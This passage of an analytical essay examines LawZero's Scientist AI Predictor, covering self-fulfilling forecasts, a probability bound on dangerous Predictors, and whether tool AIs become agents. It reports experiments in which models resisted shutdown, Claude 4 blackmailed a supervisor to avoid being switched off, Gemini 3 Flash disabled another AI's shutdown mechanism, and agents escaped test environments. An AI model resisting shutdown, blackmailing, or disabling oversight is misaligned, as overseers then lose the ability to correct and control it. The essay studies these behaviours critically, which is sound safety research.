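People must also specify the harm, and the guarantee can cover only the harm they specify. They can describe it in ordinary language, which is much easier than writing inequalities about a network's outputs, and the Predictor is supposed to allow for several interpretations. The paper concedes that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that this definition can be imperfect because it guides only the guardrail and the analysis.

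### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose savers stay calm if a forecast puts the chance of a run on their bank below 50 per cent, and the actual chance is then 10 per cent. If the forecast is 50 per cent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the actual chance becomes 90 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent would be wrong, because the actual chance would be 10 per cent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate.

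A Predictor trained on scores from actual outcomes might learn to prefer one of these forecasts. Under the logarithmic penalty from the first section, both have an expected penalty of about 0.33. But if panic made a run 99 per cent likely, forecasting panic would have an expected penalty of only 0.06. Training would then favour the forecast that ruined the bank, because its outcome would be easier to predict.

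In LawZero's design, the Predictor estimates how likely a run would be if the scaffold announced a probability q, for a series of values of q. The scaffold, not the Predictor, then finds the values of q that equal the resulting estimate and chooses one using auditable criteria written by people. One permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here means announcing 10 per cent.

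Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once announced. Suppose drivers stay at home if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50 per cent or more, which makes the actual chance 20 per cent, and all set out if the forecast is lower, which makes it 80 per cent. The scaffold can then choose the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50 per cent, wrong by 30 points.

Answering the hypothetical questions accurately is hard, and Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem. The scaffold announces only one forecast, so nobody observes what the others would have caused. Testing them could be irresponsible, as it would be for a regulator to announce a 90 per cent chance of a bank run just to see the effect.

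Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is less worried that a forecast influences people than that the system can choose among self-fulfilling answers. People consult a forecaster because they want the answer to affect what they do, but a capable system might learn to exploit any freedom in that choice. Heitzig would therefore have the system report a set of probabilities. Whichever part of the set people act on, the resulting probability must lie in the set, and every value in the set must be one that could arise in this way. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so a fixed rule can select it.

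In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10, 80 or 90 per cent would make that forecast correct. To find the smallest set, the system starts with the chance of success if it gives no forecast, 40 per cent. It then works out what the chance would be if it announced that figure, and repeats this with each new figure. The values fall from 40 to 31 to 27 and approach 10. The smallest set includes 10 but not 80 or 90, because the starting value is below 80, which divides the values that lead to 10 from those that lead to 90. A second rule, which includes every self-fulfilling value, gives the whole range from 10 to 90 per cent, which is of little use to the founder.

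Heitzig accepts that choosing between these rules is a real decision, so this approach still depends on human judgement. Like LawZero's scaffold, it moves that judgement into a rule that people set in advance and can inspect. This is better than a preference hidden in a network, but the rule still isn't neutral. Almost everyone would want the forecast that saves the bank, but if forecasts of 40 and 60 per cent for an election candidate would both come true, whoever writes the rule helps to choose the winner.

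### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The central result, Theorem 5.26, concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would increase the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The paper measures this increase using the exact posterior, so a Predictor can't count as safe by underestimating its own risk.

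The proof sorts all possible Predictors into loss bands. Each band contains the Predictors whose loss falls within the same narrow range, so they are about equally accurate overall. Two numbers then describe the danger:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random parameters, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

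The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that training is in that band times the share of Predictors there that are dangerous. By definition, that share is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. Since the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, the sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

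Suppose there are only two bands. Before training, one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the first band and one in ten billion in the second. Training raises each share by a factor of at most 100, and reaches the first band with a probability of 30 per cent and the second with 70. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most

0.3 × 10^−7 + 0.7 × 10^−8 = 3.7 × 10^−8

which is below C_bad × R_shell = 100 × 10^−9 = 10^−7.

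If we assume C_bad is finite, the rest is simple algebra, as the paper says. Whether the result is reassuring depends on the size of the two factors. If R_shell is one in a trillion, the bound changes with C_bad as follows.

| C_bad | Bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a trillion |
| 1,000 | One in a billion |
| 1 million | One in a million |
| 1 trillion | 1 |
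| 1,000 trillion | 1,000 |

A probability can never exceed 1, so the last two rows contain no information.

The paper also gives a simpler result that does not need C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, and the system is safe if the posterior with its guardrail is safe. Every real training run stops before reaching this limit, so the theorem matters because it also covers imperfectly trained networks.

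### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to winning at Go by playing random moves. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01^100, or 10^−200.

The paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, which makes 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

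0.01^10,000 = 10^−20000

The one in 100 is only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors are related.

This caveat matters because one mistake inside a network can affect thousands of answers. Suppose that one Predictor in 100 underestimates the harm of encouraging lonely people to rely on a chatbot. It might approve all 10,000 replies for that reason alone. One in 100 Predictors would then be dangerous without needing a hidden goal. More generally, according to the paper's more detailed analysis, dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

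Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little, because even a large random sample can miss something very rare. It would also be almost impossible to draw such a sample from the bands that matter most, because networks with random parameters almost never predict well.

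### Whether training could find them anyway

Useful skills are also extremely rare among random networks. If a program guesses at random among 100 categories for each of 10,000 photographs, the chance that every guess is right is again 10^−20000. Training still readily finds networks that label nearly all their training photographs correctly, because every correct label lowers the loss.

Bengio's team replies that the Scientist AI's training doesn't favor harm in the same way, because causing a disaster doesn't lower the loss as correct predictions do. This is a good reply, and the whole argument depends on it. Comparing Predictors within a loss band accounts for skills that lower the loss, because training that makes a network more accurate moves it into another band. The remaining question is whether networks that predict well also tend to make coordinated, harmful errors.

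Dangerous Predictors could be common in the bands with the lowest loss, however rare they are elsewhere, if goal-seeking were an efficient way to predict. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* presents an older version of this worry. Even if developers only fit a model to past observations, the model that fits best may plan towards goals, because such a model is more general than a collection of rules of thumb.

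The team answers that the best possible Predictor is the posterior, which contains descriptions of agents but has no goal for its answers to serve. A hidden planner that served its own ends would have to depart from the posterior on questions about harm. The loss penalises every departure, but the penalty could be tiny. Suppose that questions about harm carry a tenth of the weight in training, spread evenly over a billion questions. A plan that needed 10,000 false answers would involve only a millionth of the total weight. A network could gain more accuracy from a planner than it lost through those answers.

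That doesn't show that training would produce such a planner. A network may use planning only to predict people, and training doesn't reward harmful uses of it. The small penalty means only that the loss protects weakly against such a planner if one appears for another reason.

Counting arguments have rarely settled such questions. Some writers on AI risk use them to reach the opposite conclusion, that training will probably produce a schemer, because many different hidden goals would lead to the same good behaviour in training. Critics object that the number of possible systems of some kind does not determine which ones training finds. The same objection applies to a reassuring count. Bengio's team partly answers it by giving the effect of training its own factor, C_bad, but the size of that factor still has to be established.

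The paper proposes testing the assumption by comparing Predictors with nearly the same loss, some of which are dangerous in a harmless substitute task. Researchers would check whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients (the directions in which changing the parameters lowers the loss), distinguishes the dangerous ones. If it does, training could favour them by accident and C_bad may be large. Otherwise, the assumption becomes more credible, at least for networks and harms like those in the test.

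### What the theorem leaves out

The authors set several dangers aside:

- Misuse. An accurate answer can help someone who wants to do harm.
- Isolated honest mistakes. The argument concerns harms that need many errors or very large ones.
- Agents built on top of the Predictor. The rest of such a system may pursue goals even if the Predictor has none.
- Several interacting Predictors. The theorem covers only one.
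- Manipulated training data. Someone might choose the data so that even the exact posterior leads to harm.

Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the guarantee is about an AI doing something bad "of its own accord". He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a greater danger than unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control.

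The exclusion of agents matters because Bengio wants to build one. In the full interview, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explains that people could ask the Predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal, and then use the answers to choose actions. He says this can fail because a clever system for choosing actions could find cases where the guardrail is wrong, much as users find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. If the guardrail wrongly approves one action in a million, a system that searches through ten million actions will have about ten such errors to exploit. As a partial remedy, Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the guardrail can reject actions when the answers about them are unreliable.

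*AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) makes the Predictor one safeguard among several. Before an agent installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate controls would limit the agent's permissions, check which system it is about to change and call in a person when necessary. This design is sensible because the Predictor's guarantee depends on unmeasured quantities, and the separate controls don't depend on the Predictor being honest.

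### A probability bound and a proof about one network

The proofs in earlier sections are about a single network. For example, a verification tool can prove that a collision-avoidance network never gives certain advice when its inputs are in a given range. Theorem 5.26 is about all the networks that a training process might produce, given its random starting point and other random choices. If the bound were one in a million, then on average at most one training run in a million would yield a dangerous Predictor at a given step. A developer can't use the theorem to find out whether a particular run produced a dangerous Predictor, and if it did, every copy of that Predictor has the same fault.

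This approach avoids two obstacles to formal verification. Nobody has to search through the on/off patterns of a huge network, so the hardness theorems don't apply, and nobody has to define harm in terms of the network's parameters. But the argument relies on premises that no proof checker can confirm. A small program can check a certificate for a finished network, and the certificate is valid regardless of who trained the network or how. The bound for the Predictor depends on how the developers trained it, and may no longer hold if an engineer keeps whichever version performed best with customers.

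## Experiments on prediction, reward and goal-seeking

The case for the Predictor assumes that AI systems acquire goals from imitating people and from being trained on reward, and that a network can learn to predict well without either. Experiments on ordinary language models test parts of these assumptions.

### What reward training does to prediction

If predicting and pursuing goals are different skills, rewarding a model for good answers might make it a worse predictor. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi et al., 2024) compared pretrained models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions of them that developers had tuned to give answers people prefer. It measured how well each version predicted the next token in nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, new scientific papers, news stories and chats.

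The tuned versions were consistently worse, even on chats like those their developers had tuned them for. Training both versions further on each collection did not close the gap.

Tuning might have distorted the models' probabilities without changing how they ranked words. To check this, the researchers had Llama 2 predict the last word of a passage and counted the wrong words it ranked above the right one. For the larger model, the average rose from 6.2 before tuning to 8.6 after. Its top prediction was right almost as often as before (66 per cent of the time, down from 68), so most of the decline was on words it already predicted poorly.

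Li and colleagues think the loss of predictive ability may be unavoidable in a model of a given size. A system that writes a long answer benefits from making its own next sentences predictable, whereas a predictor has to preserve all the uncertainty in other people's writing. When tuned models answered the same question 100 times, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 of the answers on average. The models seemed to steer towards these fixed phrases and vary the text between them.

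The experiment supports the claim that good text prediction does not need reward. It is weaker evidence that reward causes the damage, because developers usually train such models on example answers before introducing rewards, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two steps. The models are also old, and predicting text is different from predicting what is true.

Tests on newer models suggest that reward training need not ruin a model's judgement of probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven such models for the kind of consistency that LawZero's loss is meant to enforce. For example, a model might see a news source's record and estimate, in separate conversations, how likely a report is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't. The other estimates should combine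 to give the first.

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, although neither model had LawZero's training. Claude Haiku 5.5 was over four times as inconsistent as GPT-6.1 Sol, measured in log-odds. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error against the true probability was about four times its inconsistency. If ordinary training already produces coherent probabilities, the Scientist AI's advantage must come from honesty, which Potash did not test.

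### Resistance to shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive test of whether models resist being switched off. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

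An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its rate fell to 2 per cent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes such results to ambiguous instructions. The user has asked for answers to all the problems, and the shutdown makes that impossible. DeepMind's researchers varied the instructions in a similar test, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

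| Instructions | Runs in which the model accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down | 100% |

The researchers counted any delay as a failure, so the 7 per cent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other runs. The model often just tried to save its results or submit them early. In a third of the failed runs with the original instructions, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

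These results are good evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake. They are weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because it also predicts that a model will accept shutdown once its work is done. One commenter on the post argued that the models do recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another replied that commitment to the assigned task explains everything in the experiment, without assuming that training has produced a general tendency toward self-preservation.

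The reply is right about this experiment. But an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task could still be dangerous if the task is large and takes years. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate for those particular instructions is probably below 0.3 per cent.

Thorstad objects to drawing conclusions about catastrophes from Schlatter and colleagues' study because it used one task, nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and only Grok 4 kept resisting at a high rate after a plain instruction to comply. The objection is fair, though it leaves open what the models would do in a task where resistance had worse consequences.

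*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a subtler effect by having models judge whether a new system should replace the one in use. When the new system was slightly better, most models favoured the switch if they were playing the new system, but tended to oppose it if they were playing the one facing replacement. The bias shrank as the new system's advantage grew. A model with an overriding goal of survival would presumably have kept arguing for itself, so this looks more like a bias that tips close decisions.

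### Blackmail and what models learn from stories

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies also took seriously harmful actions in such scenarios.

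Anthropic's later investigation, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concluded that reward training was mostly not the cause of the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, which taught it little about how to behave as an agent with tools. In the blackmail scenario, it therefore fell back on what it had learned from text and continued what looked like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

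Some of the evidence for this comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also declined during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if the rewards were causing it.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers trained a pretrained model on fiction about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary example chats. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on them. Training on a larger collection that included documents about Claude's principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

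The model that skipped the stories had learned from text and example chats, without any reinforcement learning in the experiment, and it still misbehaved. Leaving out reward is therefore not enough to make a model safe, and LawZero agrees. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) demonstrates this more directly. After training on example answers that argued for a model's continued operation, a model made the same kind of argument in new situations. In one, the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model used the note to recommend keeping itself running during a migration. The researchers put the behaviour into the examples on purpose, so the experiment shows that imitation can spread such behaviour but provides little evidence of how often ordinary text does so.

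An agent with access to an email account can send a real threat even if it is only role-playing, but whether it is role-playing does affect the remedy. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test.

The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less reassuring than others because Anthropic trained both models on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In their experiments, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave cut the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people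 on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and carried over better to other situations.

The wording of a test can also encourage misbehaviour. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw almost no scheming for self-preservation once it removed language stressing how important the model's goal was. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz used no such language and still found models protecting other models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a friendly history with. Imitation might explain this, since people write a great deal about loyalty to friends. A confused instruction about the model's own task doesn't explain it very well.

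### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing versions of one model during training better isolates the effect of reward. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers published versions from many points in its training. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

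The researchers gave 16 versions the same 76 tasks on themes such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deception. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning.

| Version | Answers with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38% | 28–49% |
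| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 12% | 5–20% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, when the model was learning from pairs of better and worse answers. By the end, the rate was below where it started. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, from 36 per cent after training on example answers to 22 per cent at the end. If rewards for correct answers steadily pushed models towards self-preservation, the rate should have risen.

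The peak may be unreliable, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers there, little better than chance. It agreed on 88 per cent for the final model. The researchers also cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. Models trained to reason often write more than that before reaching a conclusion, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some of the decline may come from answers that were cut off before they revealed anything.

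The test also measures only what a model writes in a single answer, without tools or a long task. Self-preservation would be most useful to a model that had tools and a long task. The first version in the comparison had already learned from example answers, so the experiment can't show how a purely pretrained model would have done.

### Bengio's explanation and its rivals

In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating* offered an explanation that combines imitation and reward. Pretrained models copy text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then strengthens goal-seeking by rewarding private reasoning that leads to correct answers, actions that complete tasks, and behaviour that human raters like.

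In Bengio's account, each kind of misbehaviour has its own mixture of causes. Flattery comes from training on approval, because people often prefer hearing what they already believe. Instrumental convergence encourages self-preservation, which is also a common theme in human writing. Agents cooperate when their goals overlap. Bengio uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for how a trained system behaves, without claiming that it is conscious. He expects the misbehaviour to worsen as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

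A rival explanation is that the AI systems are pursuing only the goal they were assigned. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that AI systems have long found "reward hacks", shortcuts that technically achieve the assigned goal but violate their designers' intentions. An agent with a broad goal and access to real systems can do great damage this way. But in some runs of a recent test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so bad task design doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

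These explanations differ in what they imply for LawZero's design.

| Explanation | What should reduce the behaviour | Could it affect the Predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Confused instructions | Clear priorities | Hardly, since it carries out no tasks, but an agent built on it could have the problem |
| Role-play learned from text | Different text, or a different way of learning from it | Yes, if it confuses what people write with what is true |
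| Flawed reward | Better rewards | Not directly, since its training does not reward results in the world |
| Self-preservation as a means to an end | Removing the end | Only if learning to predict creates a goal |

Bengio's account is hard to refute with tests on today's models, because nearly all of them have learned from both imitation and reward. Imitation can explain misbehaviour that appears before reinforcement learning, and reward can explain any increase afterwards. The OLMo results and Anthropic's experiments count against a simple version in which more reward always means more misbehaviour, since the effect seems to depend heavily on what is rewarded. These findings also suggest that imitation is the more important cause in scripted tests, which weakens the case for getting a safe predictor just by stopping after pretraining.

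### Tests of the Scientist AI itself

The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid learning goals from text by treating most statements as claims that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper describes what the data-labelling software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The paper's argument is theoretical and does not rest on results from a trained system.

Labelling errors could make the Predictor's answers wrong. If the software read "the drug caused no serious side effects" in a company's press release and recorded it as a measurement, the Predictor would treat it as fact and underestimate the drug's risks in every answer that depended on it. Recording most statements as claims makes such errors less likely, but only a trial can show how often they would still happen across billions of documents.

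Kutasov and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the format of training text affects what a network learns from it. They taught models the same information about Claude either as documents or as chats in which the assistant stated it. The models trained on documents recalled the facts better and fabricated less. The researchers suggest that the chats may have taught the models that the assistant character invents things when asked about the subject. If so, a network can learn something about the speaker when its developers meant to teach it a fact, which is the confusion LawZero wants to prevent. But the researchers did not mark statements as claims or facts, and the models remained ordinary chatbots.

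LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. They will start as guardrails for systems such as Claude and Gemini. A successful guardrail would be useful, but an ordinary language model can also estimate risks, so success would be weak evidence for the assumption about goals unless LawZero had trained the guardrail from scratch in the way the theory requires.

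### Results that would count for or against the assumption

A direct test would be to train two networks of the same size on the same texts, without any reward, and label every statement as a claim or a fact for only one of them. Researchers could then ask both about falsehoods that many people repeat. If only the network trained with labels gave the falsehoods low probabilities, the labelling would have worked. If both repeated the falsehoods, the Predictor would have no sound basis for judging harm.

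The replacement test could show whether either network's predictions are biased towards keeping it in use. Researchers would ask the network how likely a new system is to outperform it, and in half the cases add that the answer will decide whether it stays in use. An honest predictor should give the same probability with or without this addition. If the labelled network consistently gave lower probabilities when told that its answer would decide whether it was replaced, that would be strong evidence against the assumption, because its training was supposed to leave it with no interest in staying in use.

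If instead only the ordinary network showed the bias, that would support LawZero's view that imitation passes on human goals and that labelling prevents it. If neither network showed the bias until researchers added reinforcement learning, reward would be the main cause, and labelling might be unnecessary for this purpose. Repeating the test with larger networks would show whether the result changes as prediction improves. This matters because the worry about hidden planners concerns very capable predictors.

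The labelled network would also have to predict well. Li and colleagues' results suggest that training without reward improves text prediction, but today's best models learned much of their skill at mathematics and programming from rewards for correct answers. A network trained without such rewards might be honest but too weak to guard a stronger agent.

Even a clean result would be limited evidence, because randomly chosen questions would probably miss the rare, coordinated errors that the theorem about the Predictor concerns.

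## The economic argument that tools become agents

A Predictor that passed every test of honesty would still have to compete with agents for customers. Gwern argues that AI that only advises will lose to AI that acts, for two reasons. An agent gets more done because it doesn't wait for a person to approve or carry out each step. It also becomes better at thinking, because choosing what to compute, look up or try next is itself a form of acting. A non-agentic AI could still be the best adviser available if Gwern is right only about speed, but if the second reason also holds, agents will give better advice too.

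### The person in the loop

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, a faster algorithm can never make the system more than twice as fast. A company therefore gains more from removing the supervisor as the AI improves.

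Supervisors may also stop improving the machine's decisions. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click. People who rarely overrule a machine also lose the skill to do so, and their approval can become a formality.

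Chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on who won. In other fields, a supervisor who knows what a client really wants, or who notices that a plan is illegal, may stay useful for much longer.

Gwern adds that customers don't want advice for its own sake. For example, a traveller wants to reach a destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there. *AGI isn't just a technology* likewise argues that people want agents because agents can do things, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes the labs' efforts to make AI more agentic to the same demand.

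### What approval costs

Suppose a task has 100 steps. The AI takes 10 seconds to do each step, and a person who earns $60 an hour takes 2 minutes to approve each one.

| Arrangement | Time | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 17 minutes | $0 |
| Approval of every step | 3.6 hours | $200 |
| Approval of the five riskiest steps | 27 minutes | $10 |

If a new model works ten times as fast, the agent finishes in under 2 minutes, but the fully supervised tool still takes 3.4 hours.

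Even if the reviewer would catch every error, a firm saves money by skipping approval whenever its own expected loss from errors is below $200. If the reviewer would catch only half of them, approval is worth half as much, and the limit rises to $400. Waiting for approval may also cost the firm money, which would raise the limit further.

If people approve only the riskiest steps, the work slows down only a little, so firms don't have to choose between full supervision and none. But someone has to know in advance which steps are risky. This is easy for a large payment, but harder for a subtle mistake that may look like routine work.

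### Harm to other people

The firm's calculation leaves out losses to other people, which economists call externalities. Suppose one run in 100 contains an error that costs the firm $10,000 and other people $50,000. The firm's expected loss per run is $100, so it skips the $200 approval. But the total expected loss is $600, so approval would have been worth three times its price.

For this reason, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, expects markets to produce more agency than is best for society. This can happen even if no firm is reckless or mistaken about the risks, because a firm can estimate its own losses perfectly and still choose an agent that does society more harm than good.

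Liability would make the firm pay for harm to others. If victims always recovered their losses, the firm would expect to pay the full $600 and would choose approval. If victims recovered their losses in only one case in ten, because they could not prove which system was at fault, the firm would expect to pay $100 + $50 = $150 and would again skip approval.

Liability is least effective at deterring catastrophes. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1,000. A firm worth $1 billion can pay at most $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit adds only $1 per run to its expected costs. Compulsory insurance could raise that figure, but no insurer could cover the largest losses either.

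Regulation can act before harm occurs. A law might require approval for particular actions, such as changing a patient's prescription, or require developers to show that an agent is safe before they sell it. The law would bind every firm in the market, so a careful firm would not lose customers to a careless one. But a crude rule could waste money, for instance by requiring an approval that costs $200 for a task in which the worst error would cost $5.

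A country's laws may not bind foreign competitors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear giving other countries an advantage, and that companies take risks for a similar reason. A company that held back a dangerous model could fall out of the race. Bengio thinks greater public concern could lead governments to regulate or to use liability, which might make investing in safety profitable even in the short term.

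### Whether agency improves thinking

Gwern's second argument is that a system that chooses its own data can learn far more from each example than one that doesn't. This would be true even if human approval took no time or money. Suppose a system has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one number lies above or below it. To locate the threshold to within 0.001, a system that receives random numbers needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A system that always asks about the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because each example halves that range.

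This system chooses its questions using only a rule for reducing its own uncertainty, and has no preference about where the threshold is. If the answers are already in a database, its choices don't change anything outside the computer. But if the threshold is the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, each question may mean giving a patient the drug, so somebody has to decide which questions are acceptable.

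Most of Gwern's examples concern choices inside the computer.

| Choice | Example | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input matter | Attention in a language model | None |
| How long to keep computing | Extra steps on hard problems | Use of time and electricity |
| Which stored examples to study | More training on rare cases | None |
| How to build the network | Automatic search over designs | None, if stored data decide which design wins |
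| Which moves to try | A Go program that plays against itself | None, because the game is simulated |
| What to show people | Video recommendations | Changes what people watch |

Gwern uses the word "action" broadly enough to include how a network directs its attention. A language model learns to do this while learning to predict text, without any reward for results in the world. LawZero's Predictor could use the same kind of network, so it would already have this advantage. Automatic design would also be compatible with consequence-invariant training, as long as developers compared designs on past data and not on how the designs' answers worked out in use.

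Gwern reports that YouTube replaced a recommendation system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning. A lead researcher called the change the largest single improvement at launch in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The gain came from taking account of how recommendations change people, which Bengio's team wants to keep out of training. This is good evidence that agency is commercially valuable, but the new system got better at influencing viewers, which doesn't show that it modeled the world better.

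A goal that concerns only a calculation can still become dangerous if the system may use any means to achieve it. Gwern cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a program searching for a solution might first plan to acquire more computers and to stop people from interrupting it. Designers can address part of this problem by limiting the search. Gwern notes that a network trained only to minimise error will spend as long as it can on every question, so designers penalise it for each extra step. They can also deny it any means of obtaining more hardware. These precautions are easier to take when the system chooses only which calculation to run next.

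Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. This is true of the best possible agent, if it has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof doesn't address safety, though, because the owner of an agent that could act has no guarantee that it will only answer.

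### Learning that requires action

Some knowledge is hard to get without acting. A collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain any successful grips, so a system that studies it can't learn what success looks like. An agent can try its best movement, see how it fails and improve it. Records of expert behaviour have gaps too. Gwern mentions Go programs that learned only from human games and responded badly to strategies so poor that no human in the records had used them.

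Bengio replies by separating two questions: what to predict from existing data, and which new data to collect. The Predictor would make the predictions without acting. It could also learn from records of other agents' actions and their results, including actions it would not have chosen. New data could come from experiments the Predictor suggests.

This reply shows that a system can learn about action without acting. But somebody has to produce the records it learns from, and useful ones may come from the agents that Bengio considers unsafe. Wiblin pointed out in the interview that earlier language models contained a great deal of knowledge but struggled to navigate a web page until developers trained them much more. A Predictor might have the same weakness, which would matter little when it judges a chemical reaction but a lot when it judges whether an agent's next click is safe.

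Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models, because its training would force it to reason in explicit steps and look for causes that still hold when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably invest in the approach if it promised better models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were too absorbed in improving their current methods to try another. Both explanations are plausible, but finding out whether he is right about the Scientist AI's capabilities would require training one.

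### A tool whose best plan is to become an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might itself propose becoming an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, which include the AI itself. If the AI is very capable, the most effective plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan need not make this step explicit. The change could be a side effect, or the plan could set things up so that people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

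The 100-step task is a small example. If someone asks an honest tool how to finish sooner and more cheaply, the obvious recommendation is to stop approving its steps, which saves over three hours and $200. The tool can recommend this without wanting freedom.

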